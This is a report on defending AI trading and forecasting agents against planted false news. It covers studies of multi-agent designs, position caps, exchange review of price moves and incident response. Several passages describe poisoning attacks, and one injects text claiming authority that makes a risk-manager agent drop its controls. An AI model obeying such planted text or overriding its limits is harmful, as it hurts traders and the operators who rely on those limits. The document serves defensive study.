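- **Chain.** A news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to the trader.
- **Central aggregator.** Three analysts study company fundamentals, technical indicators and market mood. An aggregator combines their reports for the trader.
- **Debate.** Three analysts write separate assessments and exchange views over two rounds. The trader then reads the whole record.

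The table shows how often the false items changed the decision to buy, sell or hold. The last column compares each team's decisions with those it made on genuine news, and the other columns use the single agent's decisions on genuine news as the baseline.

| Arrangement | Concrete false event | Claimed agreement among sources | All five kinds of item | All five, against own clean decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
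| Single agent | 100% | 88% | 75% | 75% |
| Chain | 12% | 53% | 28% | 31% |
| Central aggregator | 12% | 10% | 9% | 9.5% |
| Debate | 100% | 88% | 74% | 83.5% |

Wang and Saxena think the aggregator works because it compares the claim with the other analysts' findings and gives the trader a hedged summary. In the debate, the analysts repeat the claim to one another until the trader sees three analysts who agree. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, point out that the benefits of debate depend on every agent being honest. In Wang and Saxena's debate, every agent was honest, but the debate still failed because the analysts had received a false story.

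This explanation is plausible but untested. The planted story appeared in an intermediate agent's output in every run of all three teams, so the aggregator did not remove it. The summary may have worked by dropping the named source or the urgent wording, since one false report stopped working on the single agent without either.

The sample is also small. Each team saw one item of each kind, on eight stocks, with five runs per stock. One more susceptible stock would raise a team's figure for a single kind of item by 12.5 percentage points. As in the single-agent tests, the teams saw no equally dramatic true reports, so a team that ignored all surprising news would also have scored close to 0%. With genuine news alone, the single agent and the aggregator team each traded only one of the eight stocks.

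Teams of agents are slower, but most prediction-market agents can tolerate the delay. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular multi-agent design, at more than four minutes per decision, which fits within a cycle of 15 to 45 minutes.

### Why the studies disagree

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, conclude that no arrangement is inherently robust. They tested teams with a market analyst, a social media analyst and a news analyst on Bitcoin and four large US stocks over 61 trading days in early 2026. In one attack, they replaced a tenth of the news analyst's articles with invented stories. They counted an attack as successful on a given day if it changed the team's decision to the trade the attacker wanted.

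| Model and attacker's aim | Majority vote | Analysts revise, then average | Chain | One agent decides from all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, sell | 1% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1, buy | 44% | 14% | 42% | 24% |
| Qwen3-235B, sell | 4% | 29% | 23% | 17% |
| Qwen3-235B, buy | 43% | 85% | 78% | 67% |

The last column's arrangement is closest to Wang and Saxena's central aggregator, and its results range from 6% to 67%. Their 9% may therefore apply only to one model and one kind of decision. The bottom row is the least certain because Qwen3 already chose to buy on most days, which left only 45 to 106 cases per arrangement.

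The direction matters under majority voting because one misled analyst out of three needs another analyst's vote to win. With GPT-4.1, at least one of the other analysts already favored buying on about 45% of the days that counted, so the misled analyst supplied the deciding vote. When Na and colleagues compromised two of the three analysts, success rose to 69%.

Even so, teams resisted the attacks better than a single agent did. Three attacks pushed toward buying, one of them by altering an agent's own instructions. Across the three, the attacks succeeded 70% of the time against the single GPT-4.1 agent and 29% to 48% of the time against the teams. The gap was smaller with Qwen3, at 88% for the single agent and 60% to 82% for the teams.

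Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*. They replayed one month of trading in Apple shares from late 2021 and planted negative posts in a social media analyst's feed, where they made up 15% to 75% of what it read. The news and fundamentals analysts saw only genuine material. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack cut a single agent's return for the month by 5 to 6 percentage points, and a basic team's by up to 4.4.

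Two other designs lost at most 1.3 points. In the first, one coordinator looked only for reasons to buy, another looked only for reasons to sell, and a third agent combined their views. In the second, three coordinators each combined a different pair of channels, and a fourth agent gave less weight to whichever coordinator disagreed with the other two. The coordinator that paired news with fundamentals, and so didn't rely on social posts, appears to have barely changed its forecast.

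Sua and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and describe the ranking as stable. The two defensive designs held up, but when planted posts made up at least 60% of the feed, the basic team lost more than the single agent (5.4 points against 5.2, then 6.1 against 4.7). The test covered only one stock and one month, so differences this small mean little.

The three studies are consistent if a team helps only when some of its agents have independent evidence against the false claim and the final agent gives that evidence enough weight. Apple's genuine news and accounts could supply such evidence. The other agents can't provide it when they know nothing about the claim, already favor the attacker's position, or have been persuaded by the misled agent. A test of this idea would need to keep the model and the news fixed, vary whether one analyst or all of them see the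 planted item, and include matching true reports.

An operator can already apply the idea by giving each agent different sources and sending their separate forecasts to an aggregator. For the drug contract, one agent could read only the regulator's documents, another only past approval rates, and a third only the news.

### Discounting a report with one source

Noticing that a report is thinly sourced doesn't help unless the forecast changes as a result. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, the AIA supervisor noted weak sourcing in 29% of attacked runs but replaced the agents' average in only 10 of 300.

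The system's own rule helps explain this, because the supervisor can overrule the average only if it reports high confidence. A supervisor that doubts the main evidence has good reason not to report high confidence, so the average stands, including the effect of the planted article.

Averaging ten agents gave little protection. The planted article changed 60% of decisions by a basic forecaster, 39% by a single AIA agent and 34% by the whole AIA system. Most of the improvement came from each agent reading about 22 passages instead of five.

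A better rule would let doubt lower the forecast directly. Let *r* be the chance that the report is true, *f*₁ the forecast if it is true, and *f*₀ the forecast without it. Then

forecast = *r* × *f*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *f*₀.

Suppose the agent puts the chance of the drug's approval at 0.40. A single outlet then reports that the regulator's reviewers support the drug. If true, the report would justify raising the forecast to 0.85. If the report has a 0.6 chance of being true, the agent should forecast 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.67, and if it has a 0.3 chance, 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.535.

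The discount also reduces the size of the order. With $20,000 to spend and a price of $0.40, an agent using the quarter-Kelly rule stakes $3,750 on a forecast of 0.85, $2,250 on 0.67 and $1,125 on 0.535. If other traders have already pushed the price to $0.60, an agent with a forecast of 0.535 would bet against approval, which would help correct the price instead of pushing it further.

The formula makes the simplifying assumption that a false report is no evidence about the event, so the forecast returns to 0.40. But someone who plants news of support for the drug may know that the application is in trouble. If a false report implied a 0.30 chance of approval, the two forecasts would fall to 0.63 and 0.465. A false report could also be an honest reporter's mistake about a decision that is close, and then 0.40 would be too low.

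The operator should estimate *r* from past reports rather than ask the model, since models often label genuine news as fabricated. If the logs contain 50 surprising reports from paid press-release wires and 45 proved true, 0.9 is a reasonable starting point. *r* should be lower for a contract that is cheap to manipulate, because attackers choose their targets and the logs may contain no attacks. Confirmation from an independent source raises *r*. If *r* is 0.6 and a second independent report is five times as likely when the first is true as when it is false, *r* rises to 0.88 and the forecast to about 0.80.

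The operator also has to decide when the discount applies. If it applied only when the supervisor mentioned weak sourcing, it would not have been used in 71% of the attacked runs. Code can instead apply the discount whenever the reports of an event trace back to one origin.

The program gets *f*₀ by removing every report from that origin and forecasting again. It gets *f*₁ by telling the model to assume the report is true, so that the model doesn't apply its own discount before the code does. If the two forecasts are close, the report hardly matters and the program can skip the calculation. The method takes one or two extra forecasts per surprising event. Nobody has published a test of such a rule.

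### Capping the order

The discount fails if the operator overestimates *r*, so the agent also needs a position cap. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, one false item led an agent with $20,000 of buying power to commit about $16,000. Capping trades based on unconfirmed news at 10% of buying power would have limited the agent to $2,000. In a market with a depth of $2,000, the smaller trade would move the price by 1 cent instead of 8 if nobody traded against the agent.

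A cap doesn't stop the report from misleading the model. In about 95% of the successful attacks in the main test, the agent switched between buying, selling and holding. The rest changed only the size of the trade. An operator who measures only how often decisions change will therefore see almost no benefit from a cap. The test should also record how much money the agent commits.

The cap has to be in code that the model can't override. Wang and Saxena examined the published code of seven trading agents and found that none of them enforces a position limit or stop-loss outside the model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a field the model fills in on its report. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the published code contains neither. An operator who builds on one of these designs will have to add the limits.

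An agent that acts as risk manager is not a substitute for limits enforced outside the model. When Na and colleagues gave a risk manager agent text claiming the authority to suspend its controls, the team of agents made the attacker's trade on 96% to 99% of the days counted. Someone who can only publish news couldn't carry out that attack directly, but it shows that the earlier analyst agents matter little if the last model both enforces the limits and makes the decision.

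A cap on each order still lets an agent build a large position over many orders. An agent that reads the same false report every 30 minutes could buy $2,000 of contracts each time and reach $16,000 in four hours. The cap should apply to the total traded on one unconfirmed event, across all cycles and all related contracts. A false approval report, for example, could affect contracts with June and September deadlines at once.

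The cap should also cover sales, because a false report can make an agent dump what it owns. But this also limits sales when the bad news is true. Suppose the agent holds 12,500 contracts, worth $5,000 at $0.40 each, and a single outlet correctly reports that the regulator has rejected the drug. The cap lets the agent sell only $2,000 worth before the contracts become worthless, so it loses $3,000 that a quick sale might have saved.

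Some operators may prefer a limit based on losses. In a simulated stock market, Wang and Saxena had 400 agents, each holding 300 shares, react to a fake headline. The price fell by about 9.6% on average at its lowest point. They then capped each holding at 300 shares and barred any agent from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position. This reduced the fall to 3.6%. The agents' first sales still went through because none had lost money yet when the headline appeared.

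A loss limit should stop the agent from trading and leave its holdings alone. A stop-loss instead sells the holding when the limit is reached. With a stop-loss at the same 3%, 400 of 450 simulated shocks ended with the price falling by more than half, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits. On a prediction market, a stop-loss could also make a well-informed agent sell to the attacker at a distorted price.

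Limits don't have to interfere much with ordinary trading. The 300-share cap equaled the agents' starting holdings, so it blocked every purchase until they had sold something. When Wang and Saxena raised the cap to 600 shares, agents based on Gemini 3.5 Flash traded as much in a calm hour as they did without limits, and the protection barely changed.

### What a cap gives up on true news

The cost of a cap depends on how early the agent finds the news. In the approval report example from the previous section, the contract is worth $0.95 if the report is true and returns to $0.40 if it is false. If the report is true, the price reaches $0.80 by the time a second source confirms it. An agent without a cap spends $16,000 immediately, while a capped agent spends $2,000 immediately and the other $14,000 only after confirmation.

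| | Agent buys at $0.50 | Agent buys at $0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on a true report, no cap | $14,400 | $4,267 |
| Profit on a true report, with cap | $4,425 | $3,158 |
| Loss on a false report, no cap | $3,200 | $7,467 |
| Loss on a false report, with cap | $400 | $933 |
| Share of false reports at which the cap breaks even | 78% | 15% |

For the agent that arrives late, the cap is inexpensive protection. It costs about $1,100 on each true report and saves about $6,500 on each false one. For the early agent, it costs nearly $10,000 on each true report and saves $2,800 on each false one. The early agent's operator would need another reason to accept the cap, such as being unable to afford several losses in a row or having little idea how often the reports are false.

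The table assumes that the whole order fills at the displayed price, so it overstates the profit the early agent gives up in a thin market. With a depth of $2,000, a $16,000 order would push the price from $0.50 to $0.58, and the profit without a cap would be about $12,200 instead of $14,400.

An operator can replace these invented prices with real ones by going through the agent's past trades. For each large order, the logs should show how many independent sources the agent had at the time, when the next one appeared, and what the contract cost by then. If the cap would have reduced profits too much, the operator can raise it for sources with a good record. Wang and Saxena suggest setting the cap in proportion to a trust score for each item, but haven't tested how well that works.

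### Cautious modes and larger models

Telling the agent to be careful is easier than writing a cap, but the protection varies. Wang and Saxena ran their agent in three trading modes and gave it ten false events about each of five stocks. The events changed 70% of its decisions in aggressive mode, 55% in medium mode and 28% in conservative mode.

The 28% average for the conservative mode combines very different results for individual stocks. False events never changed the decision on Apple, Microsoft or Nvidia, which the agent had planned to leave alone, but they changed 70% of decisions on Amazon and Tesla, which it had planned to buy. On Tesla, the agent was easier to mislead in the conservative mode than in the aggressive mode, where false events changed 50% of decisions. Wang and Saxena didn't measure how much true news the conservative mode ignored.

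Caution can also favor the trade the attacker wants, because selling on bad news looks like the careful choice for someone who owns the stock. In another test, Wang and Saxena used a prompt in which a risk manager urged the trader to protect its capital. DeepSeek V4 Flash still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases after each false headline, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in at least 20.

On a prediction market, an agent in cautious mode could trade only when its forecast is far from the price. If it requires a gap of 15 cents and the price is $0.40, a weak rumor that raises the forecast from 0.40 to 0.50 produces no order. A dramatic false report that raises the forecast to 0.85 would still trigger an order, though the discount and the cap would reduce its size.

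A larger model helps against some attacks but can't replace these limits. When Wang and Saxena replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o, the share of decisions changed by five of their strongest false items fell from 65% to 44%. But most of the concrete false events still misled GPT-4o, and GPT-5 did no better overall.

Newer models show a similar mix. Wang and Saxena gave three models a 300-share holding and a false, unsourced report that the company's accounts were under official investigation. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

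The researchers also replayed famous hoaxes. GPT-5.6 Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about the false Associated Press tweet and a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and its stated reason was usually that the news needed confirmation. But models may not apply the same caution to press releases. All three sold everything every time they read a fake press release modeled on one that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 2000.

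Old hoaxes can also make a model look more skeptical than it is. Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in only 28% of cases when it saw the original Associated Press tweet, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", it sold in 96% of cases. An operator comparing models should test them on newly invented events, which can't have appeared in their training data.

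## Human review of large price moves

An exchange can have a person look into large price moves, then stop trading or warn traders if the story behind a move seems false. Unlike someone who runs an AI trader, the exchange can't see what the trader read, but it can see the orders from every account. Its review could protect even people who have never heard of poisoning. But most large moves come from genuine news, so careless review would mainly interrupt honest trading.

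### Why most alarms would be false

Large price moves are normal on a prediction market, whereas a stock rarely doubles in a minute. Nearly every contract ends at $0 or $1, and its price often moves most of the way there as soon as the event happens. A goal, a court ruling or an inflation figure can easily move a price by 40 cents.

Suppose an exchange has 200 large price moves a day, and two of them are caused by false content. Reviewers halt trading in 80% of the false cases and, by mistake, in 10% of the genuine ones. The table compares reviewing every move with reviewing only those that no independent source confirms. All the numbers are invented.

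| | Every large move | Unconfirmed moves only |
|---|---|---|
| Moves reviewed per day | 200 | 20 |
| Moves that rest on false content | 2 | 2 |
| False moves stopped | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Genuine moves stopped | 19.8 | 1.8 |
| Share of stops that are right | 7% | 47% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in both columns. They make about 12 mistaken stops for each correct one in the first column but only about one in the second, because they see fewer genuine moves there.

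Software can do much of the screening. It can check the price of a football contract against the official score feed, or the price of an interest rate contract against the central bank's page. For other news, it can group copies of the same story and count the independent sources that remain.

An attacker who fakes a second source would escape review. If one of the two daily false stories had a faked second source, reviewers would stop only 0.8 false moves a day, or 40% of the total. The exchange should also review a small random sample of the confirmed moves to learn how often false stories pass the screen.

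### Choosing the trigger

US stock exchanges already have an automatic trigger, called limit up-limit down (LULD). The SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012, after a sudden crash in May 2010, and made it permanent in 2019. According to the LULD Plan's website, trades must stay within a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, the band is 5% either way for large companies' shares above $3 and 10% for most others. If the highest bid reaches the top of the band, or the lowest offer reaches the bottom, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel those orders. Otherwise the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, and can add five more.

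A prediction market shouldn't copy the stock rule's percentages. Under them, a contract at $0.90 could move 18 cents either way, while the opposite contract, at $0.10, could move only 7.5 cents. The two prices express the same forecast, so the band should be the same number of cents for both.

The right threshold for human review is hard to choose. In the illustrative attack earlier, planted news moved the price by 9 cents and made the attacker a profit, and a move of about 3.5 cents would have covered the fees. A 10-cent threshold would miss that attack, but lowering it to 3 cents would trigger reviews all day. The exchange can limit a low threshold to thin markets, contracts on which someone will base a decision, and moves that look suspicious for another reason, such as many accounts buying within minutes of one another with no confirmed news.

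A trigger that looks back only five minutes also misses slow moves. A price that climbs by one cent a minute is never more than about 3 cents from its five-minute average, even if it rises 40 cents in 40 minutes. The exchange can add a second trigger that compares the price with its level a day and a week ago. Neither trigger will catch an attacker who plants mildly slanted stories for a month and shifts the price by half a cent a day, because honest changes of opinion look the same. Reviewers can better look for slow poisoning in the agents' records of which passages determined their forecasts.

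### The review, step by step

The time limits here are a starting point, and an exchange should adjust them once it knows how long its reviewers take.

1. Software looks for confirmation in the settlement source, official feeds and independent news reports. If it finds any, it logs the move and trading continues.

2. If it finds none, it pauses the contract for five minutes, tells traders why and sends the case to a reviewer.

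3. The reviewer finds where the story first appeared and compares the time with the price record. If the price rose before the story came out, someone may have known that it was coming. A leak of true news can produce the same pattern.

4. The reviewer looks for independent confirmation that the software missed, such as a local radio report or a video from the scene.

5. The reviewer contacts the person or organization that the story is about, using contact details the exchange already has. A planted article could supply a false phone number. A clear denial is strong evidence, though organizations sometimes deny true stories. Silence tells the reviewer very little.

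6. The reviewer checks who traded beforehand. In the illustrative attack, one account bought 10,000 contracts before the article appeared and sold them as the price rose. Lucky traders do this too, so the pattern is a reason to look more closely at the account but not enough to call the story false.

7. Within five minutes, the reviewer either reopens trading or extends the pause once, to 30 minutes in total. If the question is still open at that point, trading resumes with a notice.

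A stop in the earlier calculation corresponds to an extended pause. With 20 reviews a day, the exchange would pause trading for five minutes on each of 18 genuine moves, and would extend about two of those pauses to up to half an hour. If it reviewed all 200 moves this way, it would pause trading for five minutes on each of 198 genuine moves.

Trading should resume by default when the reviewer's time runs out. Otherwise anyone who can invent a story that is hard to check could keep a market closed. The reviewer can reopen the contract without comment, with a notice, or with a temporary limit on how much each account can buy. The reviewer can also refer suspicious accounts for investigation, whether or not the pause continues.

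In its notice, the exchange should state only what it has found, for example "The drug regulator told us at 2:10 p.m. that it had made no decision." A vaguer warning of "possible misinformation" would also move the price, and in the wrong direction if the report were true. Trading programs need to receive the notice too. Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook requires it to announce emergency actions on its website, by email and through its API, which programs use to trade. An agent that ignores such messages could resume buying as soon as trading reopens, so its operator should have code that blocks new orders until someone has read the notice.

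### Pauses, bands, warnings and delays

The exchange does not have to pause trading during a review. The table sets out four responses.

| Response | If the story is false | If the story is true |
|---|---|---|
| Pause trading | Misled agents can't buy and the attacker can't sell | Nobody can act on the news or get out of a position |
| Narrow the price band | The price moves less, but misled agents can still buy within the band | The price stays wrong until the band moves |
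| Publish a warning | Only traders who read and believe it benefit | Some traders may doubt genuine news |
| Keep trading, but delay any decision based on the price | The decision is safer, but misled traders still lose money | The decision comes later |

A narrow band works poorly for prediction markets. If the regulator really has approved the drug, the contract should go from $0.40 to about $0.95. With a 10-cent band and a five-minute pause each time the price reaches the edge, the rise would trigger five pauses, totaling 25 minutes.

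An auction can make the same move in one step. Cboe's *Regulatory Halt* describes a period after a stock halt in which traders can enter orders but not trade, followed by an auction that reopens the market. An Interactive Brokers tutorial shows that some futures markets also let traders keep quoting during short automatic pauses and publish an indicative opening price. This would help a reviewer, because traders who know that a story is false could enter orders against it during the pause, and the indicative price would show whether others were starting to agree.

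Delaying the decision is the least disruptive response for a decision market. A company choosing between a spring and an autumn launch can usually wait a day while someone checks a report. Most contracts on sports or elections involve no decision to delay, so the exchange has to choose among the other three responses.

In one respect, pauses are safer on Kalshi than on markets where people trade with borrowed money. Kalshi's traders must deposit enough to cover their largest possible loss, so a pause can't leave them unable to sell while a lender demands more cash. But a pause on Kalshi doesn't stop trading on the same question at Polymarket, while the stock rule covers every US stock exchange at once. Agents that use Polymarket's price as a signal would still see the distortion.

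### Whether halts help prices settle

The evidence from stock markets is mixed. *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (Lee, Ready and Seguin, 1994) compared trading after halts with trading after similar price moves that had not led to a halt. Prices were more volatile after the halts, and trading volume stayed higher into the third day. *Nasdaq Trading Halts* (Christie, Corwin and Harris, 2002) found that volatility rose sharply when traders had only five minutes to post quotes before trading resumed, but much less when a stock reopened the next day after 90 minutes of quoting.

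The second result suggests that a longer pause with visible orders works better than a very short one, though news also had more time to spread while stocks stayed closed overnight. Neither study separated false news from true news. Volatility after a halt isn't always bad, since a wrong price has to move to be corrected.

In a newer paper published by the SEC, Moise and Flaherty (2017) counted how often pauses and clearly erroneous trades occurred before and after the limit up-limit down rule began. Such counts can show whether the rule prevents erroneous trades, but not whether pauses lead to more accurate prices. Repeated pauses in the same stock were common enough that the exchanges amended the rule, and a Markets Media commentator expected the change to reduce them. Fidelity notes that trading halted across the whole stock market four times in March 2020, and that a price can jump when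 trading resumes.

The stock rule also has a different purpose. According to the SEC, its pauses are meant to accommodate fundamental price moves, so they give traders time to agree on a new price but don't require anyone to check whether the news is true. A pause helps against poisoning mainly if someone uses it to get the news confirmed or denied. Five minutes might have been enough for the false Associated Press tweet, which the AP quickly disowned, but it would not be enough for an invented accounting scandal.

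### What Kalshi and Polymarket can do now

Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook lets it stop trading but doesn't set a price move that would trigger a halt automatically. Trading runs around the clock except during maintenance. In an emergency, an authorized official can suspend trading, reduce position limits or cancel a contract and return traders' money. Kalshi must tell the CFTC within 24 hours. The rulebook defines emergencies to include any attempt to manipulate a contract, which would cover planted news. An honest reporting error would have to fit a broader category for unusual and adverse circumstances.

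The exchange can also block a single account's orders, limit the account to closing existing positions, or hold back a withdrawal if the money is relevant to an investigation. These powers are useful when a reviewer suspects one buyer but doesn't want to interrupt everyone else's trading.

Surveillance software alerts Kalshi's compliance staff to unusual trading, and they can identify who placed each order and when, to the millisecond. According to a Kalshi disciplinary notice, a candidate for the US Senate in Virginia traded on his own primary on January 27, 2026, and admitted on a call with the exchange the next day that the trades were improper. A next-day follow-up is fast for a disciplinary case, but a false story can distort a price and disappear within an hour.

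Traders can rarely get trades canceled afterward. Kalshi's *Trade Cancellation Rule Update* (2025) limits cancellations mainly to platform malfunctions and mistaken orders. A trader must ask within 15 minutes and pay a $10,000 fee, which Kalshi refunds only if its own platform was wholly at fault. Any trade within 20 cents of the contract's fair value stands. In the illustrative attack, the misled agents together lost about $4,200 on a 9-cent move, so the fee would have exceeded their losses and the trades would have stood anyway. The rule allows for some malfunctions of automated trading systems, but an agent that trades on a false article has not malfunctioned.

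An exchange may also be unable to undo trades on its own authority. In July 2026, Kalshi adopted an emergency rule to liquidate certain trades involving Michigan residents after a state court case. The CFTC (2026) suspended the rule and told Kalshi to honor the trades. Its order began a 90-day review with a 30-day public comment period, according to LexBlog's *CFTC Stays Kalshi Emergency Rule, Directs Exchange to Honor Trades* (2026). The case suggests that stopping bad trades early is more dependable than reversing them later, though it didn't involve false news.

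Polymarket's US exchange runs a control desk that watches trading in real time, employs outside surveillance specialists and has an agreement with the National Futures Association, an industry regulator, to investigate violations. Polymarket US's *Market Integrity* lists penalties from fines to suspension but describes no price bands or pauses. According to Polymarket, users can report suspicious trading by email, and those on its separate blockchain platform can use the chat service Discord. FOX 13 Seattle's *Prediction market Kalshi reveals new insider trading rules* (2026) describes a reporting feature that Kalshi announced in March 2026. A trader who knows that a story is false has a reason to speak up, but such reports could help a reviewer only if someone reads them within minutes.

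Most of the recent changes target insiders. Kalshi now collects employment information before people can trade in its riskier markets, according to Coin360's *Kalshi Adds Employment Checks for Higher-Risk Markets*. These checks may stop a regulator's employee from trading on an unannounced approval, but they won't identify someone who planted a false article about the approval, because that person can work anywhere.

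Some pauses last much longer than a review. In November 2026 Kalshi paused contracts on words that Donald Trump might say, to comply with a CFTC order (CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order*). The CFTC had raised concerns about manipulation, and Kalshi has until December 11 to respond, according to DL News' *CFTC orders Kalshi to pause certain Trump speech contracts*. A long pause makes sense when the problem is the contract itself, but an exchange checking a single doubtful story usually needs an answer the same day.

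### Averaging prices before a decision

An organization that bases a decision on a market can use the average price over several days instead of the last price. If a false story distorts the price by *d* cents for *h* hours, an average over *H* hours changes by

*d* × *h*/*H*.

A 20-cent distortion that lasts two hours moves a 72-hour average by 20 × 2/72, or about 0.6 cents. Someone who looked at the price during those two hours would see it off by the full 20 cents.

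MetaDAO, a cryptocurrency organization, decides on each proposal by opening two markets in its own token, META, one for passing and one for failing. According to Neodyme's *Security Peer Review*, a trader exchanges META and a digital dollar for a "pass" version and a "fail" version of each. Someone who likes the proposal buys META in the pass market and sells it in the fail market. If the proposal passes, the pass versions turn back into ordinary tokens and the fail versions become worthless.

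The markets run for three days. The proposal passes if the average price in the pass market is at least 3% higher than in the fail market, according to Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World*. Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview* adds that the price used in the average can move only a limited amount at a time.

That limit further reduces the effect of short distortions. Suppose the counted price can change by one cent every ten minutes. During a two-hour, 20-cent distortion, the counted price would rise by only 12 cents and then take two hours to come back down, adding about 0.3 cents to the 72-hour average instead of 0.6. But a genuine 55-cent move would take more than nine hours to count in full.

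Averaging fails when the decision is close. Suppose the pass price is 2.5% above the fail price, just short of the 3% the proposal needs to pass. A false story that widens the gap by ten percentage points would have to last only 3.6 hours to change the outcome. If the two prices were equal, the same story would have to last almost 22 hours. Averaging also fails when nobody can disprove the story within the averaging period.

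True news that arrives late causes the opposite problem, because it barely moves the average. If an accurate report six hours before the close justifies a 20% gap where there had been none, the average gap reaches only 1.7% and the proposal fails. Delphi Digital also warns that averaging creates problems. An organization can keep the market open longer when important news arrives near the end, or exclude the hours affected by a story that proved false. It should write these rules before the market opens, because afterward people will know which side each choice favors.

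Solana Compass' *What is Futarchy?* quotes an account of a well-known attempt to buy a result at MetaDAO. A trader spent $250,000 pushing up the pass price of a proposal to buy $50,000 of META from the organization. The proposal still failed, which is encouraging, but the trader used only money. A false report could have persuaded some other traders to buy as well.

Others also might not trade as heavily against a manipulated price next time. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that a proposer can buy enough pass tokens to get a proposal over the threshold. Traders oppose this by selling pass tokens, but a holder who sells them gives up the underlying tokens if the proposal passes. People who want to keep their tokens may therefore leave the price alone, and averaging will not correct it.

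### Mistakes, fatigue and provoked halts

Reviewers can also believe a false story, especially if they use the same search services as the agents, so the procedure includes contacting the named party directly.

People also tend to defer to a machine's judgment. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people do a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though their instruments contradicted it. An exchange whose software scores each story as likely true or false should have reviewers record their own opinion before they see the score.

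Frequent false alarms can also lead people to dismiss an important alert by habit. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies of prescribing software and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of its safety alerts. Overriding them was often reasonable, because many of the alerts were of little use.

An exchange could easily overlook reviewer fatigue. Suppose tired reviewers stop 40% of false moves instead of 80%, and also stop half as many genuine moves as before. The share of stops that are correct stays at about 7%, but three times as many false moves get through. The exchange can measure the problem by adding invented test cases to the reviewers' queue, on a copy of the system that can't affect real trading or publish anything.

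Reviewers may also have conflicts of interest. Anyone who knows a pause is coming could trade ahead of it, and an exchange that earns fees on every trade has a reason to keep markets open. Kalshi bars its compliance staff from trading, but its January 2025 rules let an affiliated company trade on the exchange under separate management. If an exchange published a record of every review, with the reason and the direction of the price move, outsiders could check whether pauses tend to favor one side.

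An attacker may even want a pause, perhaps to stop others from selling just before a deadline or to freeze a price that people are watching. Causing one can be cheap. In a market with a depth of $2,000 per one-cent move, someone could push the price from $0.40 to $0.50 by spending $20,000, and would lose about $2,200 if it then fell back. A planted story might do the same for less. The exchange can limit each contract to two pauses a day and use warnings after that. It should also avoid settling contracts at a frozen price. Under its rulebook, Kalshi can pay out at the last traded price when it can't determine the outcome, but must send the case to a committee if that price seems unfair. Cases where the price moved just before a pause should always go to the committee.

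## Investigating a suspected attack and applying the law

After an alarm, the operator has to stop the agent from trading on the suspect report, find out whether the report caused the trade, and save evidence that an exchange or regulator can use. The alarm might come from an exchange's review of a price move, a publisher's retraction or the operator's own monitoring. Whether anyone broke the law depends largely on what the report's author knew and intended, which the agent's logs can't show.

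### Logs to keep before anything goes wrong

An attacker can delete a false article within an hour, and the same search may return different pages the next day. The agent therefore has to save these records on ordinary days:

- the full text of every retrieved passage, including those a filter removed, with its address, the retrieval time and the publication time shown on the page
- the prompt, the model version and settings, every forecast and the agent's stated reasons
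- the market price the agent saw, the order it sent, and the exchange's order number and execution times
- every stored note, with its sources and the later forecasts that used it
- every change to the code, the trading limits or the list of sources, and who approved it

All times should come from one synchronized clock, and the agent should not have permission to edit the records. Storage is cheap at this scale, since an agent that follows 20 contracts, forecasts every 30 minutes and reads 22 passages of 3 kilobytes each time produces about 63 megabytes of text a day, or 23 gigabytes a year.

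US manipulation rules don't require these logs. When the CFTC wrote its main anti-manipulation rule, a petroleum trade group asked it to make firms log significant changes to their trading algorithms, including how the algorithms interpret digital news and social media. The agency declined in *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011), saying the request was beyond the scope of the rule. It added that it may consider a failure of supervision when deciding whether someone broke the rule, so good logs can also protect the operator.

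### What to do after an alarm

1. **Stop new orders and save the evidence.** The operator blocks orders on the contract and related ones, copies the logs, and saves the suspect page before it changes. Selling everything immediately could mean selling at the distorted price, so a person should decide what to do with existing positions.

2. **Find the passage that decided the forecast.** The agent's stated reasons suggest where to look, but a model can leave out what influenced it. A better test is to rerun the forecast from the saved text with one passage removed at a time. Suppose the drug agent forecast 0.58 with everything included. Five reruns without a trade journal's article average 0.31, while removing any other passage leaves the average between 0.56 and 0.60. If repeated forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.04, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error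 of about 0.025. The drop of 0.27 is therefore clear, and the other changes could be chance. When several sites carry the same story, the operator has to remove all the copies together, because removing one may change nothing.

3. **Compare publication times with trades.** A page can display a false publication time, so the operator should also look for the earliest time at which a search service or web archive recorded it. The operator can compare this with its own orders and the public price record. Only the exchange can usually see who bought beforehand.

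4. **Suspend the source.** Blocking one author, feed or section loses less genuine news than blocking a whole site. The operator should also search the logs for other contracts on which the agent used the same source.

5. **Correct the agent's memory.** The operator removes every note based on the false report, and every later note based on those notes, but keeps copies as evidence. The agent then makes new forecasts for all the affected contracts. Before it trades again, the operator should replay the incident on a test copy to check that the fix works.

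6. **Notify the exchange and the regulator.** The report should include the contract, the saved page, the times and the operator's own order numbers. The operator should ask the exchange to preserve its account records, and should also alert the publisher and whoever the story is about.

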